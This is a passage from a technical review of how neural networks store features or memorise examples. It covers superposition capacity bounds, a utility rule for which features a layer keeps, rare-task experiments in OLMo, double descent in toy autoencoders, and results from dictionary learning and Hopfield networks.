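The $k^2$ comes from the way interference adds up. Give each feature a random direction whose $m$ entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. Two such directions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{m}$. A reading picks up at most $k$ of these overlaps, so it is accurate enough if each overlap is below $\epsilon/k$, which requires $m$ to be at least of order $k^2/\epsilon^2$. The logarithm allows for the worst of the roughly $n^2/2$ pairs. With the constants from the proof by Garg and colleagues, a suitable set of directions exists whenever

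$$m > \frac{4k^2\ln n}{\epsilon^2}.$$

For a million features with $k = 10$ active and $\epsilon = 0.5$, this gives about 22,100 dimensions. For the 10,000 features in Henighan and colleagues' experiments, it gives about 14,700, which is more than the 10,000 needed to give every feature its own dimension. The guarantee is useful only when the number of features is much larger than $k^2$.

Garg and colleagues show that no arrangement avoids the near-quadratic growth. They start with the table of how strongly each reading responds to each feature. If the layer is too narrow, any modest subset of the features must contain a pair that interferes by more than $\epsilon/k$. A theorem about graphs then implies that some feature has at least $2k$ others interfering with it. At least $k$ of those push its reading in the same direction, so an input that activates only $k$ such features produces an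 error above $\epsilon$.

Garg and colleagues also show that a bias and an activation function don't significantly increase the number of features that a layer can hold. This is consistent with the toy network, where a ReLU let two rare features share one dimension, because the bound requires accurate readings for every combination of $k$ features. The toy network fails whenever both features are active, and it succeeds on average only because that seldom happens.

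Training usually minimises average error, so the worst combination may matter little if it almost never occurs. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, analyses this easier requirement. If the directions are random and the feature values don't depend on them, the $k$ overlaps have different signs and partly cancel. Their sum is then typically about $\sqrt{k/m}$ instead of $k/\sqrt{m}$. For one particular set of active features and no other noise, all $n$ readings are accurate with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

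$$m \geq \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

About 1,160 dimensions are enough for 10,000 features with ten active, if $\epsilon = 0.5$ and a 1% chance of failure is acceptable. The same random directions will fail on some other combinations of ten features. In simulations with up to 4,096 features, Vompa found that a more precise version of this estimate was most accurate where failures were rare.

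### Detectors for whole examples

When a network stores training examples, $T$ example detectors replace the $n$ features in these formulas. Each example should turn on only one detector, even if it is an image with ten active features, so $k = 1$. For 10,000 stored examples and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the random construction needs 148 dimensions, a hundredth of what it needs for 10,000 features with ten active. Storing ten times as many examples adds about 37 dimensions.

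This is the easiest case because each reading contains at most one unwanted overlap, so interference never accumulates. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove that overlap completely, which is how the polygon in the previous section stores many examples in two dimensions.

The calculation assumes that the network can turn on only the right detector. This is easy only when the examples share few features, as the previous section showed. The bounds are also in terms of dimensions and allow each weight unlimited precision, so they don't limit the number of bits per parameter.

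### Which features a network keeps

The bounds concern whether a good arrangement of features exists, and they count all features equally. In training, some features are worth more than others. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) derives a simple rule for which features are worth keeping when there isn't room for them all.

In their model, each example belongs to one of several tasks, and task $a$ appears with frequency $\pi_a$. The input is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Each task's answer depends on certain directions in the input, which are its features. Feature $j$ accounts for variance $\lambda_{a,j}$ in the answer, and different tasks use perpendicular directions. A shared linear layer of width $m$ compresses the input, and a separate linear decoder for each task computes the answer. If the layer drops a feature, the error on that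 task rises by the feature's variance, and the average error over all the data rises by

$$u_{a,j} = \pi_a\lambda_{a,j}.$$

Huang and colleagues call this the feature's utility. Since the directions are perpendicular, the utilities of the kept features add up, so the best layer of width $m$ keeps the $m$ features with the highest utilities.

Take two tasks with frequencies 0.95 and 0.05, and let the variance of feature $j$ be $1/j^2$ in both.

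| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | common task, first | 0.950 |
| 2 | common task, second | 0.238 |
| 3 | common task, third | 0.106 |
| 4 | common task, fourth | 0.059 |
| 5 | rare task, first | 0.050 |
| 6 | common task, fifth | 0.038 |

A layer of width four uses all its dimensions for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. A layer needs width five to learn the rare task's first feature and width ten to learn its second. In a very wide layer, the rare task gets about 19% of the dimensions despite supplying only 5% of the data, because the common task's later features explain so little. Frequency alone doesn't determine what the layer keeps, since the rare task would get its first dimension at width two if the common task had only one feature.

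In this model, every direction is present in every input, but the task that uses a direction can be rare. This differs from feature sparsity in the toy autoencoder, where a rare feature is absent from most inputs. The arithmetic is still similar, because a feature active with frequency $p$ contributes $p$ times its average squared strength to the autoencoder's error.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on mixtures of 32 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. They trained networks of different widths on inputs with 1,024 dimensions and drew new examples at every step. In the simplest test, each task had one feature, and the frequency of the $r$-th most common task was proportional to $1/r^2$, so the most common task made up about 62% of the data and the rarest about 0.06%. The rule predicts that a network needs width $r$ to learn task $r$, and the observed widths matched this almost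 exactly. In another test, they made the rare tasks more complex, spreading their variance over more features. Some features of the rarest task entered the network before the later features of more common tasks, as expected from their utilities.

Huang and colleagues trained networks of six widths, from 8 to 256, for a million steps instead of 100,000, and the narrow networks still didn't learn the tasks that didn't fit. Even a narrow layer could have learned one of these tasks by giving up something more useful, so the tasks weren't too hard for the networks to represent.

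The main weakness of the theorem is that its layer is linear. Linear layers don't benefit from superposition, so each feature either gets a dimension or is ignored. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained ReLU autoencoders on features of unequal frequency and found that the outcome depends on the weight decay. With strong weight decay, the networks kept roughly the most frequent features and ignored the others. The error was then close to the combined frequency of the ignored features times their average squared strength, which is the same utility calculation. With weak weight decay, or a modified form of weight decay that pushed every direction towards length one, the networks represented nearly all the features with overlapping directions.

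If the $i$-th most common feature has frequency proportional to $1/i^{1.2}$, doubling the width should reduce the error by about 13% when the network drops rare features, but by half when it stores them all in superposition. The error should halve in the second case because the squared overlap between many directions packed into $m$ dimensions falls as $1/m$. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they examined. Such models may store rare features with more interference instead of dropping them at a sharp threshold. If so, the utility rule would better describe which features get the directions with the least interference than which features are stored at all.

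### How common tasks erase rare ones

A rare feature may deserve a place by its utility and still be hard to learn, because long stretches of training contain no example of it. Huang and colleagues explain the difficulty with a single neuron that has to serve two perpendicular task directions. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the neuron's direction and that of the common task. A rare example increases the angle, and each common example then reduces it. If the angle starts small at $\theta_0$, after $G$ common examples with step size $\eta$ it is about

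$$\theta_G \approx e^{-2\eta G}\,\theta_0.$$

With a step size of 0.01, about 14% of the change made by a rare example remains after 100 common examples. Less than 0.005% remains after 500, so training on the next rare example starts almost from scratch.

Extra width helps because common tasks change the network only while they have error left to reduce. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined gradient of the common tasks, which determines how they change the shared layer, is at most proportional to the square root of their remaining error. Once a wide network has learned the common tasks' useful features, those tasks' updates become weak and no longer overwrite what it has learned from rare examples. The threshold for keeping a rare feature is the same as in the utility rule. In the two-task example, the common task's fourth feature, with utility 0.059, will displace the rare feature,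 with utility 0.050, but its fifth, with utility 0.038, won't.

Huang and colleagues separated the effect of gaps from that of frequency by withholding the rare task for a fixed number of steps, then supplying all the missed examples in one batch. This kept the average frequency the same in every run. With the longest gap, 1,280 steps, about 400 of the 512 examples in that batch were rare. Networks of every width retained less of the rare task when the gaps were longer, but retention fell much more steeply in narrow networks. They learned something from each batch with rare examples but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept enough to build on.

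Two datasets can contain a feature equally often and still differ in how well a narrow network learns it, if the feature's examples are evenly spread in one dataset and bunched together in the other.

### Rare tasks in OLMo

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in language models. They trained five sizes of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The models are labelled as having 4M to 4B parameters, and their hidden widths range from 64 to 4,096. The researchers inserted two artificial tasks into this text, which was unlikely to contain them otherwise.

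Both tasks used 100 randomly chosen tokens, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a third token indicated whether the first token's value was smaller than the second's. In the addition task, the third token's value was the sum of the other two, modulo 100. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, and the models trained on half of them. The frequency of task instances ranged from roughly a thousand per batch to one every ten batches.

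Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models did. On the comparison task, when the inserted sequences made up between $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ and $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$ of the data, size affected only how fast the models learned. Models of different sizes with the same error on ordinary text had about the same error on the task. At $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, or one instance per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another, each at a different level, even as they got better at ordinary text. The larger models also did better at this frequency for the same amount of computation.

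Huang and colleagues also varied the spacing of the examples while keeping their average frequency the same. They inserted $G$ examples every $G$ batches, with $G$ ranging from 1 to 100. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer gaps raised the error.

They then inserted 100 instances of the comparison task every 100 batches and compared gradients in the first-layer neurons most involved in it. They measured how closely each batch's gradient aligned with the combined gradient of all 10,000 pairs, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In batches containing the task, alignment averaged 0.04 in the 300M model (spread 0.04) and 0.08 in the 1B model (spread 0.02). For the gradient from ordinary text alone, it averaged 0.10 in the 20M model (spread 0.09) and almost exactly zero in the 1B model (spread 0.02).

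These numbers fit the account of reduced interference but don't establish it. A steady positive alignment would help the model learn the task, so the evidence for interference in the 20M model is mainly the large variation between batches. Random directions are also closer to perpendicular in wider layers, which could produce some of the difference whatever the task. The behavioural results don't depend on this measurement, but they come from two small artificial tasks. Huang and colleagues also didn't test models above 4B parameters, models trained for unusually long on their data, or extreme frequencies.

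### Retaining a task and memorising an example

Every batch in the synthetic experiments was new, so the wide networks can't have retained individual examples. They retained directions that all examples of the rare task use. These are generalising features in the sense used in earlier sections, however rare they are.

Memorisation is harder to rule out in the OLMo runs. With one instance per batch, a full run of about 50,000 batches includes each of the 5,000 training pairs ten times on average, so a model could lower its training error by storing them. But larger models also did better on held-out pairs, which storing the training pairs alone can't explain. Huang and colleagues also found that models relied on a single direction in the first layer for the comparison task, and that this direction encoded the hidden order of the tokens. When they replaced a token's position along this direction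 with another token's, a model's answer changed as expected from that order in 96% of cases.

A model with high accuracy on held-out pairs may still have stored some training pairs. Huang and colleagues didn't measure memorisation scores, which would show whether the models predicted any pair better because they had trained on it.

They do suggest that memorisation helps a model learn rare tasks. A few examples aren't enough to reveal a general rule, so what the model keeps from them must be partly specific to those examples, and the rule emerges as these traces accumulate. This fits the results for the larger models trained on frequent addition examples, whose accuracy on held-out pairs rose only after they had fitted the training pairs, a delay called grokking. But the gradient measurements track movement towards the whole task, not towards any one pair, so they don't show whether the models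 keep traces of individual examples, as the explanation assumes.

For a single training example, the utility rule gives Jermyn's threshold from the previous section. Storing the example is more useful than keeping a shared feature if the example appears more than $T/n$ times.

The rule covers only whether the example is worth the space. If a passage appears just once in a language model's training data, whatever the model stores from it has to survive all later updates without being reinforced. A model can recover from partly forgetting a rare task because new examples of the task keep arriving, and the OLMo experiments tested only that easier case.

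## How much data does it take to learn features rather than examples?

The toy autoencoder stores examples when its training set is small and learns features when the set is large. To find where the change happens, Henighan and colleagues trained networks with two hidden dimensions on datasets of many sizes, all with $n = 10{,}000$ and $p = 0.001$. With up to about 700 examples, each has dimensionality close to $2/T$, as in the polygons described earlier. With about 5,000 or more, five features form a pentagon. Between these sizes, examples and features both have low dimensionality, and neither forms a clear shape when plotted.

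### The peak in test error

The networks do worst on new examples at intermediate dataset sizes. Henighan and colleagues trained four networks at each size, each on a different random dataset, and the average test error peaked clearly between the two regimes. This is a form of double descent, in which test error rises as the dataset grows and then falls again.

In the original experiment, test error peaked at about 1.01, just above the error of 1 that a network would get by always returning zeros, since all examples have squared length one. Learning five of the 10,000 features perfectly lowers the error by only about 0.0005, because those five hold about 0.05% of the squared length. Still, in an online discussion of the paper, one of its researchers pointed out that only the networks that had learned features did better than random on new examples.

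More data probably hurts because new examples begin to overlap with stored ones. With five training examples, a new example has about a 5% chance of sharing a feature with any of them, so its hidden vector is usually close to zero and the network returns almost nothing. With 700 training examples, a new example shares about seven features with the training set as a whole. The network then returns a blend of the wrong examples, and large weights make that output larger. In Jermyn's replication, test errors in the middle range reached 5,000, which means typical outputs were about 70 times as long as the inputs.

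Henighan and colleagues attribute the double descent peak to compression. Two numbers can't represent 10,000 features exactly, so some error always remains, and it acts like the label noise that explanations of double descent often involve. Label noise means wrong answers in the training data, which a network can fit only by distorting its other predictions. The toy data have none, because the target is the input itself.

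Compression alone doesn't cause double descent, however. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) proves that linear autoencoders don't show it. The paper does find double descent in non-linear autoencoders as the dataset, the network or the training time grows, but its experiments used data contaminated with noise, outliers or examples from a different source. The toy autoencoder, which has a ReLU, shows double descent on clean data, so contamination doesn't seem to be necessary when the hidden layer is narrow enough.

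The peak also occurs with hidden layers of other widths. Henighan and colleagues varied $T$ and $m$ together and found regions where a larger dataset raised the test error and others where a wider layer raised it. With $m = 4$, where training is more reliable, lowering the weight decay made the peak higher, and raising it from the usual 0.01 to 1.0 removed the peak. Longer training also made the peak higher. Hobbhahn found double descent with a different measure of error, and in networks with a ReLU between two separate weight matrices.

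### Two explanations for the switch

Jermyn asked the original researchers what determines the dataset size at which a network starts to learn features. They suggested that either storage fails, for example because weight decay limits the large weights that a larger polygon needs, or features start to recur in different combinations. In the earlier photo example, a network can't tell the dog from the beach without photo D, which has a dog and rain, because the two otherwise appear only together.

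The explanations make different predictions. If weight decay causes storage to fail, raising it should make the network switch to features at a smaller dataset size. Jermyn trained networks with different rates of weight decay and found that the switch didn't move. If recurrence matters, the switch should come when each feature has appeared some fixed number of times. A feature appears $Tp$ times on average, so the required dataset size should be proportional to

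$$\frac{1}{p} = \frac{1}{1 - S}.$$

Jermyn varied the sparsity and plotted the dimensionality of the features against $Tp$ instead of $T$. The curves then lined up, and the switch from learning examples to learning features came at roughly ten appearances per feature.

Jermyn called this suggestive but doubted that it was the whole story. The curves lined up less well in networks with more hidden dimensions. He was also puzzled that the highest feature dimensionality fell as the dataset grew beyond the switch.

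Chance differences between features may account for some of this, though nobody has tested that explanation. A network with two hidden dimensions learns only five features, probably the ones most common in its dataset. With 5,000 examples, the average feature appears five times, but the fifth most common of 10,000 features appears about 14 times. With 20,000 examples, the numbers are 20 and about 36. The most common features therefore exceed the average by a smaller factor in a larger dataset, which could reduce their share of the hidden layer. A wider network also has to learn less common features, so it may not switch all at once.

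### Does the weight-decay result rule out storage failure?

Jermyn's result is strong evidence against a simple version of the storage explanation, but it is a less sensitive test than it appears. In the earlier calculation for perfect storage in two dimensions, the squared weight grew as $T^3/20$, so if more weight decay cut a network's squared weight to a tenth, the largest polygon it could hold would shrink only by a factor of about 2.2. That is smaller than the factor of four between the dataset sizes at which Jermyn's networks and the original ones switched.

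*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) compares two mechanisms that a network might use to fit the same training data, one that memorises and one that generalises. In the paper, a mechanism is efficient if it produces large outputs from small parameters. The memorising mechanism becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because it has to memorise nearly every new example. The generalising mechanism already handles new examples correctly, so its efficiency stays the same. The two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and above that size the generalising mechanism is more efficient.

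Training favours the more efficient mechanism only if there is some weight decay, but the strength of the weight decay doesn't affect the dataset size at which the two mechanisms are equally efficient. This critical size should therefore stay the same when weight decay changes, as Jermyn found. In this account, the network can still store examples above the critical size, but storing them is less efficient than learning features.

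Varma and colleagues found support for the theory in networks that had first memorised their training data and later learned to generalise. When they continued to train such a network on a dataset well below the critical size, it went back to memorising. With a dataset near the critical size, a network ended up partly memorising and partly generalising, and reached 83% accuracy on new examples.

It's uncertain how well this argument applies to the autoencoder. Varma and colleagues studied classifiers, in which both mechanisms can fit the training data perfectly, so weight decay can determine which one the network learns. But in the autoencoder, a pentagon of five features removes almost none of the error. Which solution the network learns at the switch therefore depends on how much error each one removes as well as how much weight it needs.

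The recurrence explanation is also incomplete, because two appearances should usually be enough to tell a feature apart from others. Two examples that share a given feature have about $np^2 = 0.01$ other features in common on average, so comparing them would isolate the feature about 99% of the time. Recurrence can explain why a network can't learn features from examples that never overlap, but not why it needs ten appearances of each feature.

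### Where the replications place the switch

Jermyn followed the original description as closely as he could and still got different numbers. His middle range started at about 100 examples instead of 700, and his networks learned features from 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. With $p = 0.001$, each feature appears 20 times in his threshold dataset and 5 times in the original one, so "roughly ten" lies between two measurements that differ by a factor of four. Neither Jermyn nor Henighan and colleagues could find the cause. Henighan and colleagues suspected a difference in training settings and said they cared more about whether the transition existed than exactly where it occurred. One of Jermyn's networks that briefly learned features and then lost them had 10,000 training examples, or exactly ten appearances per feature.

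Two rough estimates help to compare the experiments. The middle range should begin when examples start to overlap. One example shares about $np^2$ features with each of the others, so it shares about one feature with the whole dataset when

$$T = \frac{1}{np^2}.$$

The middle range should end when features have recurred ten times, at $T = 10/p$. The first formula is only an estimate, and the factor of ten in the second comes from Jermyn's plots.

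| Experiment | $n$ | $p$ | Estimated start, $1/(np^2)$ | Reported start | Estimated end, $10/p$ | Reported end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 0.001 | 100 | 700 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Jermyn | 10,000 | 0.001 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Hobbhahn | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | about 70 | 1,000 | about 500 |

Hobbhahn reported that double descent came ten times earlier than in the original, so the sizes in his last row are the original's reported sizes divided by ten.

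The estimates are about the right size but don't predict either boundary closely. Jermyn's middle range begins where the formula puts it, while the original's begins at seven times that value. A dataset can have some overlap before storage breaks down, and how much probably depends on how the network was trained.

Dividing the second estimate by the first gives $10np$, or $10k$. The middle range should therefore cover a wider span of dataset sizes when each example has more active features, reaching a factor of 100 with ten active features. The reported ranges span factors of 7 and 200, which are too inconsistent to confirm or reject the estimate. All three experiments used $k = 10$, so they don't test whether the span widens as $k$ increases.

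### Is it the number of features or their frequency?

The recurrence rule and a rule based on the number of features both predict Hobbhahn's earlier peak, because his features were ten times as frequent and he had a tenth as many of them. His result therefore doesn't favour either rule over the other.

There is a serious argument for such a rule. Henighan and colleagues remark that when $T$ is much smaller than $n$, it must be easier to represent the examples than the features. Jermyn's threshold for repeated examples, $R > T/n$, makes this more precise. For an example that appears once, it gives $T < n$, so the switch should come at about

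$$T = n.$$

At this size, each feature has appeared $np = k$ times. In the original data $k = 10$, so ten appearances per feature and one example per feature both mean 10,000 examples. The "ten" in the recurrence rule could therefore be the number of active features per example.

Jermyn says he tested different sparsities but doesn't give the value of $n$, so we can't tell whether his test separates the two rules. If he kept $n$ at 10,000 while changing $p$, the switch moved even though the number of features stayed the same, and the rule $T = n$ is wrong. If he instead kept $k$ at 10, as he did in his experiments with repeated examples, both rules predict the curves he found.

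A single extra run with the original's 10,000 features and Hobbhahn's frequency of 0.01 would settle most of this. The table gives the dataset size at which each rule predicts the switch, relative to the original experiment. For comparison, it includes the possibility that the switch simply follows the overlap between examples.

| $n$ | $p$ | $k$ | Recurrence, $T \propto 1/p$ | Count, $T \propto n$ | Overlap, $T \propto 1/(np^2)$ |
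|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 1/10 | 1 | 1/100 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 1/10 |

The second row is Hobbhahn's experiment, and all three rules predict his result. In the third row, they predict a shift of ten, no shift and a shift of a hundred. The fourth row changes only the number of features, as a check. All the runs would need the same code and several random datasets, since two attempts at the same experiment have already differed by a factor of four.

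Both new runs have 100 active features per example. In the third row, two examples share one feature on average, so the training examples are never close to perpendicular. The clean polygons might then not appear at any dataset size, and the experimenter would have to locate the switch using only the features.

In experiments that vary sparsity, undertraining can also look like superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test in which a network had 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, so superposition was unnecessary. Yet at sparsities of 0.95 and 0.99, about 8% and 82% of the features, respectively, appeared to be in superposition because the network had trained too little. At high sparsity, each feature appears in few batches, so a number of steps that is enough for common features leaves rare ones half learned. Jermyn's setup avoids the most direct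 form of this problem because every update uses the whole dataset. In a replication with small batches, slow learning could look like a change in the amount of data needed.

### What dictionary learning proves

An older field of mathematics asks a similar question without neural networks. In dictionary learning, each observed example is a mixture of a few directions from an unknown list, called the dictionary. With examples as columns, the data are

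$$Y = AX,$$

where the columns of $A$ are the $n$ unknown directions and $X$ is a sparse table of how strongly each one is active in each example. The table of photographs would be such an $X$. The task is to recover both $A$ and $X$ from $Y$ alone, apart from the order and scale of the features.

No method can recover a feature that never appears. This gives the simplest lower bound, which Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, compare to the problem of collecting a full set of coupons. After $T$ examples, a given feature is still missing with probability about $e^{-Tp}$, so about $ne^{-Tp}$ features are missing altogether. This number falls to one when

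$$T = \frac{\ln n}{p}.$$

For the toy data, the bound is about 9,200 examples, or 9.2 appearances per feature. It depends mainly on feature frequency, since having ten times as many features at the same frequency adds only 2.3 appearances per feature.

Its closeness to Jermyn's ten appearances is probably a coincidence. A network that learns five features doesn't need all 10,000 to appear in its training data. The original networks switched to learning features at 5,000 examples, when about 67 features would still be missing from the dataset.

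Spielman and colleagues also proved that order $n\log n$ examples determine the features uniquely if the features are sparse enough, the examples have as many dimensions as there are features, and there is no noise. An earlier argument had required $k + 1$ examples of every possible combination of $k$ active features, or about $3 \times 10^{34}$ examples for the toy data. When $k$ is constant, order $n\log n$ matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

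A unique answer may still be hard to find. Spielman and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that looks for sparse rows of $X$, but their proof required order $n^2\log^2 n$ examples and at most about $\sqrt{n}$ active features. They conjectured that $n\log n$ examples would be enough. Błasiok and Nelson (2016), in *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm*, proved this for a version that guides its search with sums of all possible pairs of examples instead of random pairs. They also showed that the original algorithm can need about $n^{1.99}$ examples even for a small chance of success.

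These results don't cover superposition. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, handle that case when the directions are nearly perpendicular. Leaving out smaller terms, their algorithm needs an order of

$$\left(\frac{1}{p^2} + nk^2\right)\log n$$

examples. The following values for the toy data leave out constant factors, so they are useful only for comparing the formulas.

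| What the data are enough for | More features than dimensions? | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing every feature (necessary) | either | $(\ln n)/p$ | 9,200 |
| Determining the features uniquely | no | $n\ln n$ | 92,000 |
| Finding them efficiently, 2012 proof | no | $n^2\ln^2 n$ | 8.5 billion |
| Finding them efficiently, 2016 proof | no | $n\ln n$ | 92,000 |
| Finding them efficiently, 2013 proof | yes | $(1/p^2 + nk^2)\ln n$ | 18 million |

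The algorithm by Arora and colleagues first checks whether two examples have a large dot product, to test whether they share a feature. It then groups examples that share the same feature and finds the group's common direction. An example with ten active features belongs to ten groups. Overlap between examples makes them hard to store, but it also allows this algorithm to find features. In the toy data, an example shares a feature with fewer than one other example on average when $T$ is below 100. At $T = 10{,}000$, each feature's group has about ten members.

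Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013), in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, use a similar grouping method and get a bound much closer to the recurrence rule. To recover the features approximately, they need a number of examples proportional to

$$\frac{1}{p}\log d,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in each example. The required number of appearances per feature therefore grows only with the logarithm of $d$. Their formula also contains a factor of at least 400 that depends on the accuracy, so it doesn't explain why ten appearances would be enough. It also requires much sparser examples. With 10,000 features, the proof allows fewer than two active features per example, and ten active features would require a dictionary of at least 1.5 million.

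Noise may increase the amount of data needed. *Performance Limits of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding* (2014) derives a lower bound on the error of any method, which suggests that the amount of data must grow as $n^2$ when the number of active features is constant. Counting unknowns gives a lower estimate. With $T$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the data contain $dT$ numbers, while the dictionary and the activity table contain $dn + nT$ unknowns. *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning* (2013) notes that if $d$ is proportional to $n$, the two totals are of the same order when $T$ is also proportional to $n$, which suggests that this many examples might be enough.

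The proofs cover a different problem from the toy experiments. A dictionary-learning algorithm has to recover every feature without being given their directions. The toy autoencoder receives each feature as a separate coordinate and learns only a handful of them. It can also lower its training error by storing examples, which the dictionary-learning algorithms can't do.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) bring the theory closer to neural networks in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, which studies sparse autoencoders. These have many more hidden units than inputs and are used to separate a language model's overlapping features. The researchers train them with an algorithm that adjusts each unit's bias to control how often the unit is active. They prove that a version of this algorithm recovers all the features when the data are sparse mixtures of the kind used in dictionary learning. Controlling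 activity should also discourage units from storing single examples. A unit that stands for one training example is active on only $1/T$ of the data, so a unit that has to be active more often must respond to something that several examples share.

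## What do exactly solvable models with hidden features predict?

The dictionary-learning algorithms in the last section can't store examples, and only experiments have shown when the toy autoencoder switches from storing examples to learning features. The Hopfield network can do both, and it is simple enough for physicists to calculate when it does each. John Hopfield proposed it in 1982 as a model of memory.

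### Storing patterns in a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network has $N$ neurons, each with the value +1 or −1, and a weight $J_{ij}$ between every pair. A pattern is a list of $N$ such values, such as a black-and-white picture with one neuron per pixel. To store $T$ patterns $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_T$, the Hebbian rule sets the weights to

$$J_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\nu=1}^{T} \xi_{\nu i}\,\xi_{\nu j}.$$

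Two neurons get a positive weight if they agree in most of the patterns and a negative one if they usually disagree. The rule just adds up the patterns, so there is no gradual training.

To recall a pattern, the network starts in some state $s$ and updates its neurons one at a time:

$$s_i \leftarrow \text{sign}\Big(\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}s_j\Big).$$

A state that no update changes is a fixed point. It is also an attractor if the network returns to it after a few neurons are flipped. Suppose a network of 100 neurons stores one pattern and starts with 90 neurons right and 10 wrong. The sum for each neuron is then about $(90 - 10)/100 = 0.8$ times its correct value, so one round of updates restores the pattern.

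Other stored patterns interfere with recall. If the network starts at pattern 1 and the patterns are random, the sum for neuron $i$ is $\xi_{1i}$ plus about $TN$ random terms of size $1/N$. Most of these cancel, leaving noise of typical size $\sqrt{T/N}$. A neuron flips if the noise opposes its correct value and is larger than 1.

Physicists have calculated that the network can store about $0.138N$ random patterns when $N$ is large. At this limit, the noise has a typical size of 0.37, which flips only about 0.4% of the neurons in the first round, but each wrong neuron disturbs the others. *Pseudo-likelihood produces associative memories able to generalize, even for asymmetric couplings* (D'Amico, Bocchi and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical match between a pattern and its attractor at the limit as 0.967. The match is the average of $s_i\xi_i$ over all neurons. It equals 1 for identical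 states and about 0 for unrelated ones, so 0.967 means about 98% of the neurons are right. Beyond the limit, the network loses all its patterns at once.

### Patterns made of hidden features

Negri, Lauditi and colleagues replaced the random patterns with patterns built from shared features in *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (2026, first circulated in 2023). In their main calculation, every example contains all the features in different amounts. Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues extended the model to sparse examples in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (2024). Both papers write $D$ for the number of features ($n$ here) and $P$ for the number of examples ($T$ here). Kalaj and colleagues write $L$ for the number of features in each example ($k$ here).

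Each feature $f_l$ is a random list of $N$ values of ±1. An example is

$$\xi_\nu = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{n} c_{\nu l}f_l\Big),$$

where exactly $k$ of the coefficients $c_{\nu l}$ are nonzero, and each of those is +1 or −1 at random. With $k = 3$ and all three coefficients positive, each neuron takes a majority vote among three features.

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
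| Feature 1 | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| Feature 2 | + | − | − | + | − | − |
| Feature 3 | − | + | − | + | + | + |
| Example | + | + | − | + | + | − |

An example differs from one of its three features at a given neuron only if the other two both have the opposite value there, which happens a quarter of the time. It therefore agrees with each feature at three quarters of the neurons on average, a match of 1/2.

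The features are hidden because the network receives only the examples. Each feature is spread across all the neurons, and every neuron's value depends on several features.

### What happens as the dataset grows

Kalaj and colleagues simulated networks with $N = 32{,}000$ neurons and averaged the results over 40 samples. They started each network at a training example, at a new example made from the same features, or at a feature. They then updated it until it stopped changing and measured how well the final state matched the starting one.

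With few training examples, the network stores each one as a fixed point in the ordinary way, while new examples and features are not fixed points. As the dataset grows, the network loses its training examples. This happens at fewer than $0.138N$ examples because examples that share features resemble one another. If all examples mix the same 960 features, two examples typically match by about 0.02, compared with 0.006 for two random patterns of this length. Negri and colleagues calculate that the storage limit falls towards zero as the number of features becomes small relative to $N$.

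Just beyond the storage limit, the fixed points are unrelated to either the examples or the features. Physicists call this a spin-glass phase, after a type of disordered magnet. With more examples, the features abruptly become fixed points, even though the network was trained only on the examples. With more still, the training examples become fixed points again, and new examples become fixed points at about the same dataset size.

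Kalaj and colleagues considered it implausible that the network would stop storing examples at one dataset size and resume at a larger one, because more examples cause more interference. They instead explain the result by the way Hopfield networks combine stored patterns. A network that stores a few patterns usually has extra fixed points, called spurious states, where three of those patterns are mixed by majority vote. Spurious states are normally a defect, but when the stored patterns are features, their mixtures are exactly the examples that the features can generate, whether or not those examples were in the training set.

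There are also too many possible mixtures for the network to plausibly store each one individually. With 960 features, there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose three and give each a sign, but a network with 32,000 neurons has only about half a billion separate weights. If the memorisation score from the first section is applied to fixed points, a training example scores close to 1 in the storage phase, because the network would lose that fixed point if the example were missing from the training set. In the last phase, the example scores close to 0, because removing it hardly changes the weights.

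This is a limited form of generalisation. The network leaves a valid new example unchanged, but Kalaj and colleagues note that a network that has learned features will probably end in an unrelated spin-glass state if it starts from a random state. Their main test started exactly at each example, so it doesn't measure how much corruption the network could correct.

### How the weights come to store features

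A calculation that ignores the sign operation shows why features replace examples. Each example is then the sum of its $k$ features divided by $\sqrt{k}$, which keeps its length the same whatever $k$ is. In an example containing feature $l$, the product $\xi_{\nu i}\xi_{\nu j}$ includes $f_{li}f_{lj}/k$. The feature appears in about $Tk/n$ examples, so it contributes

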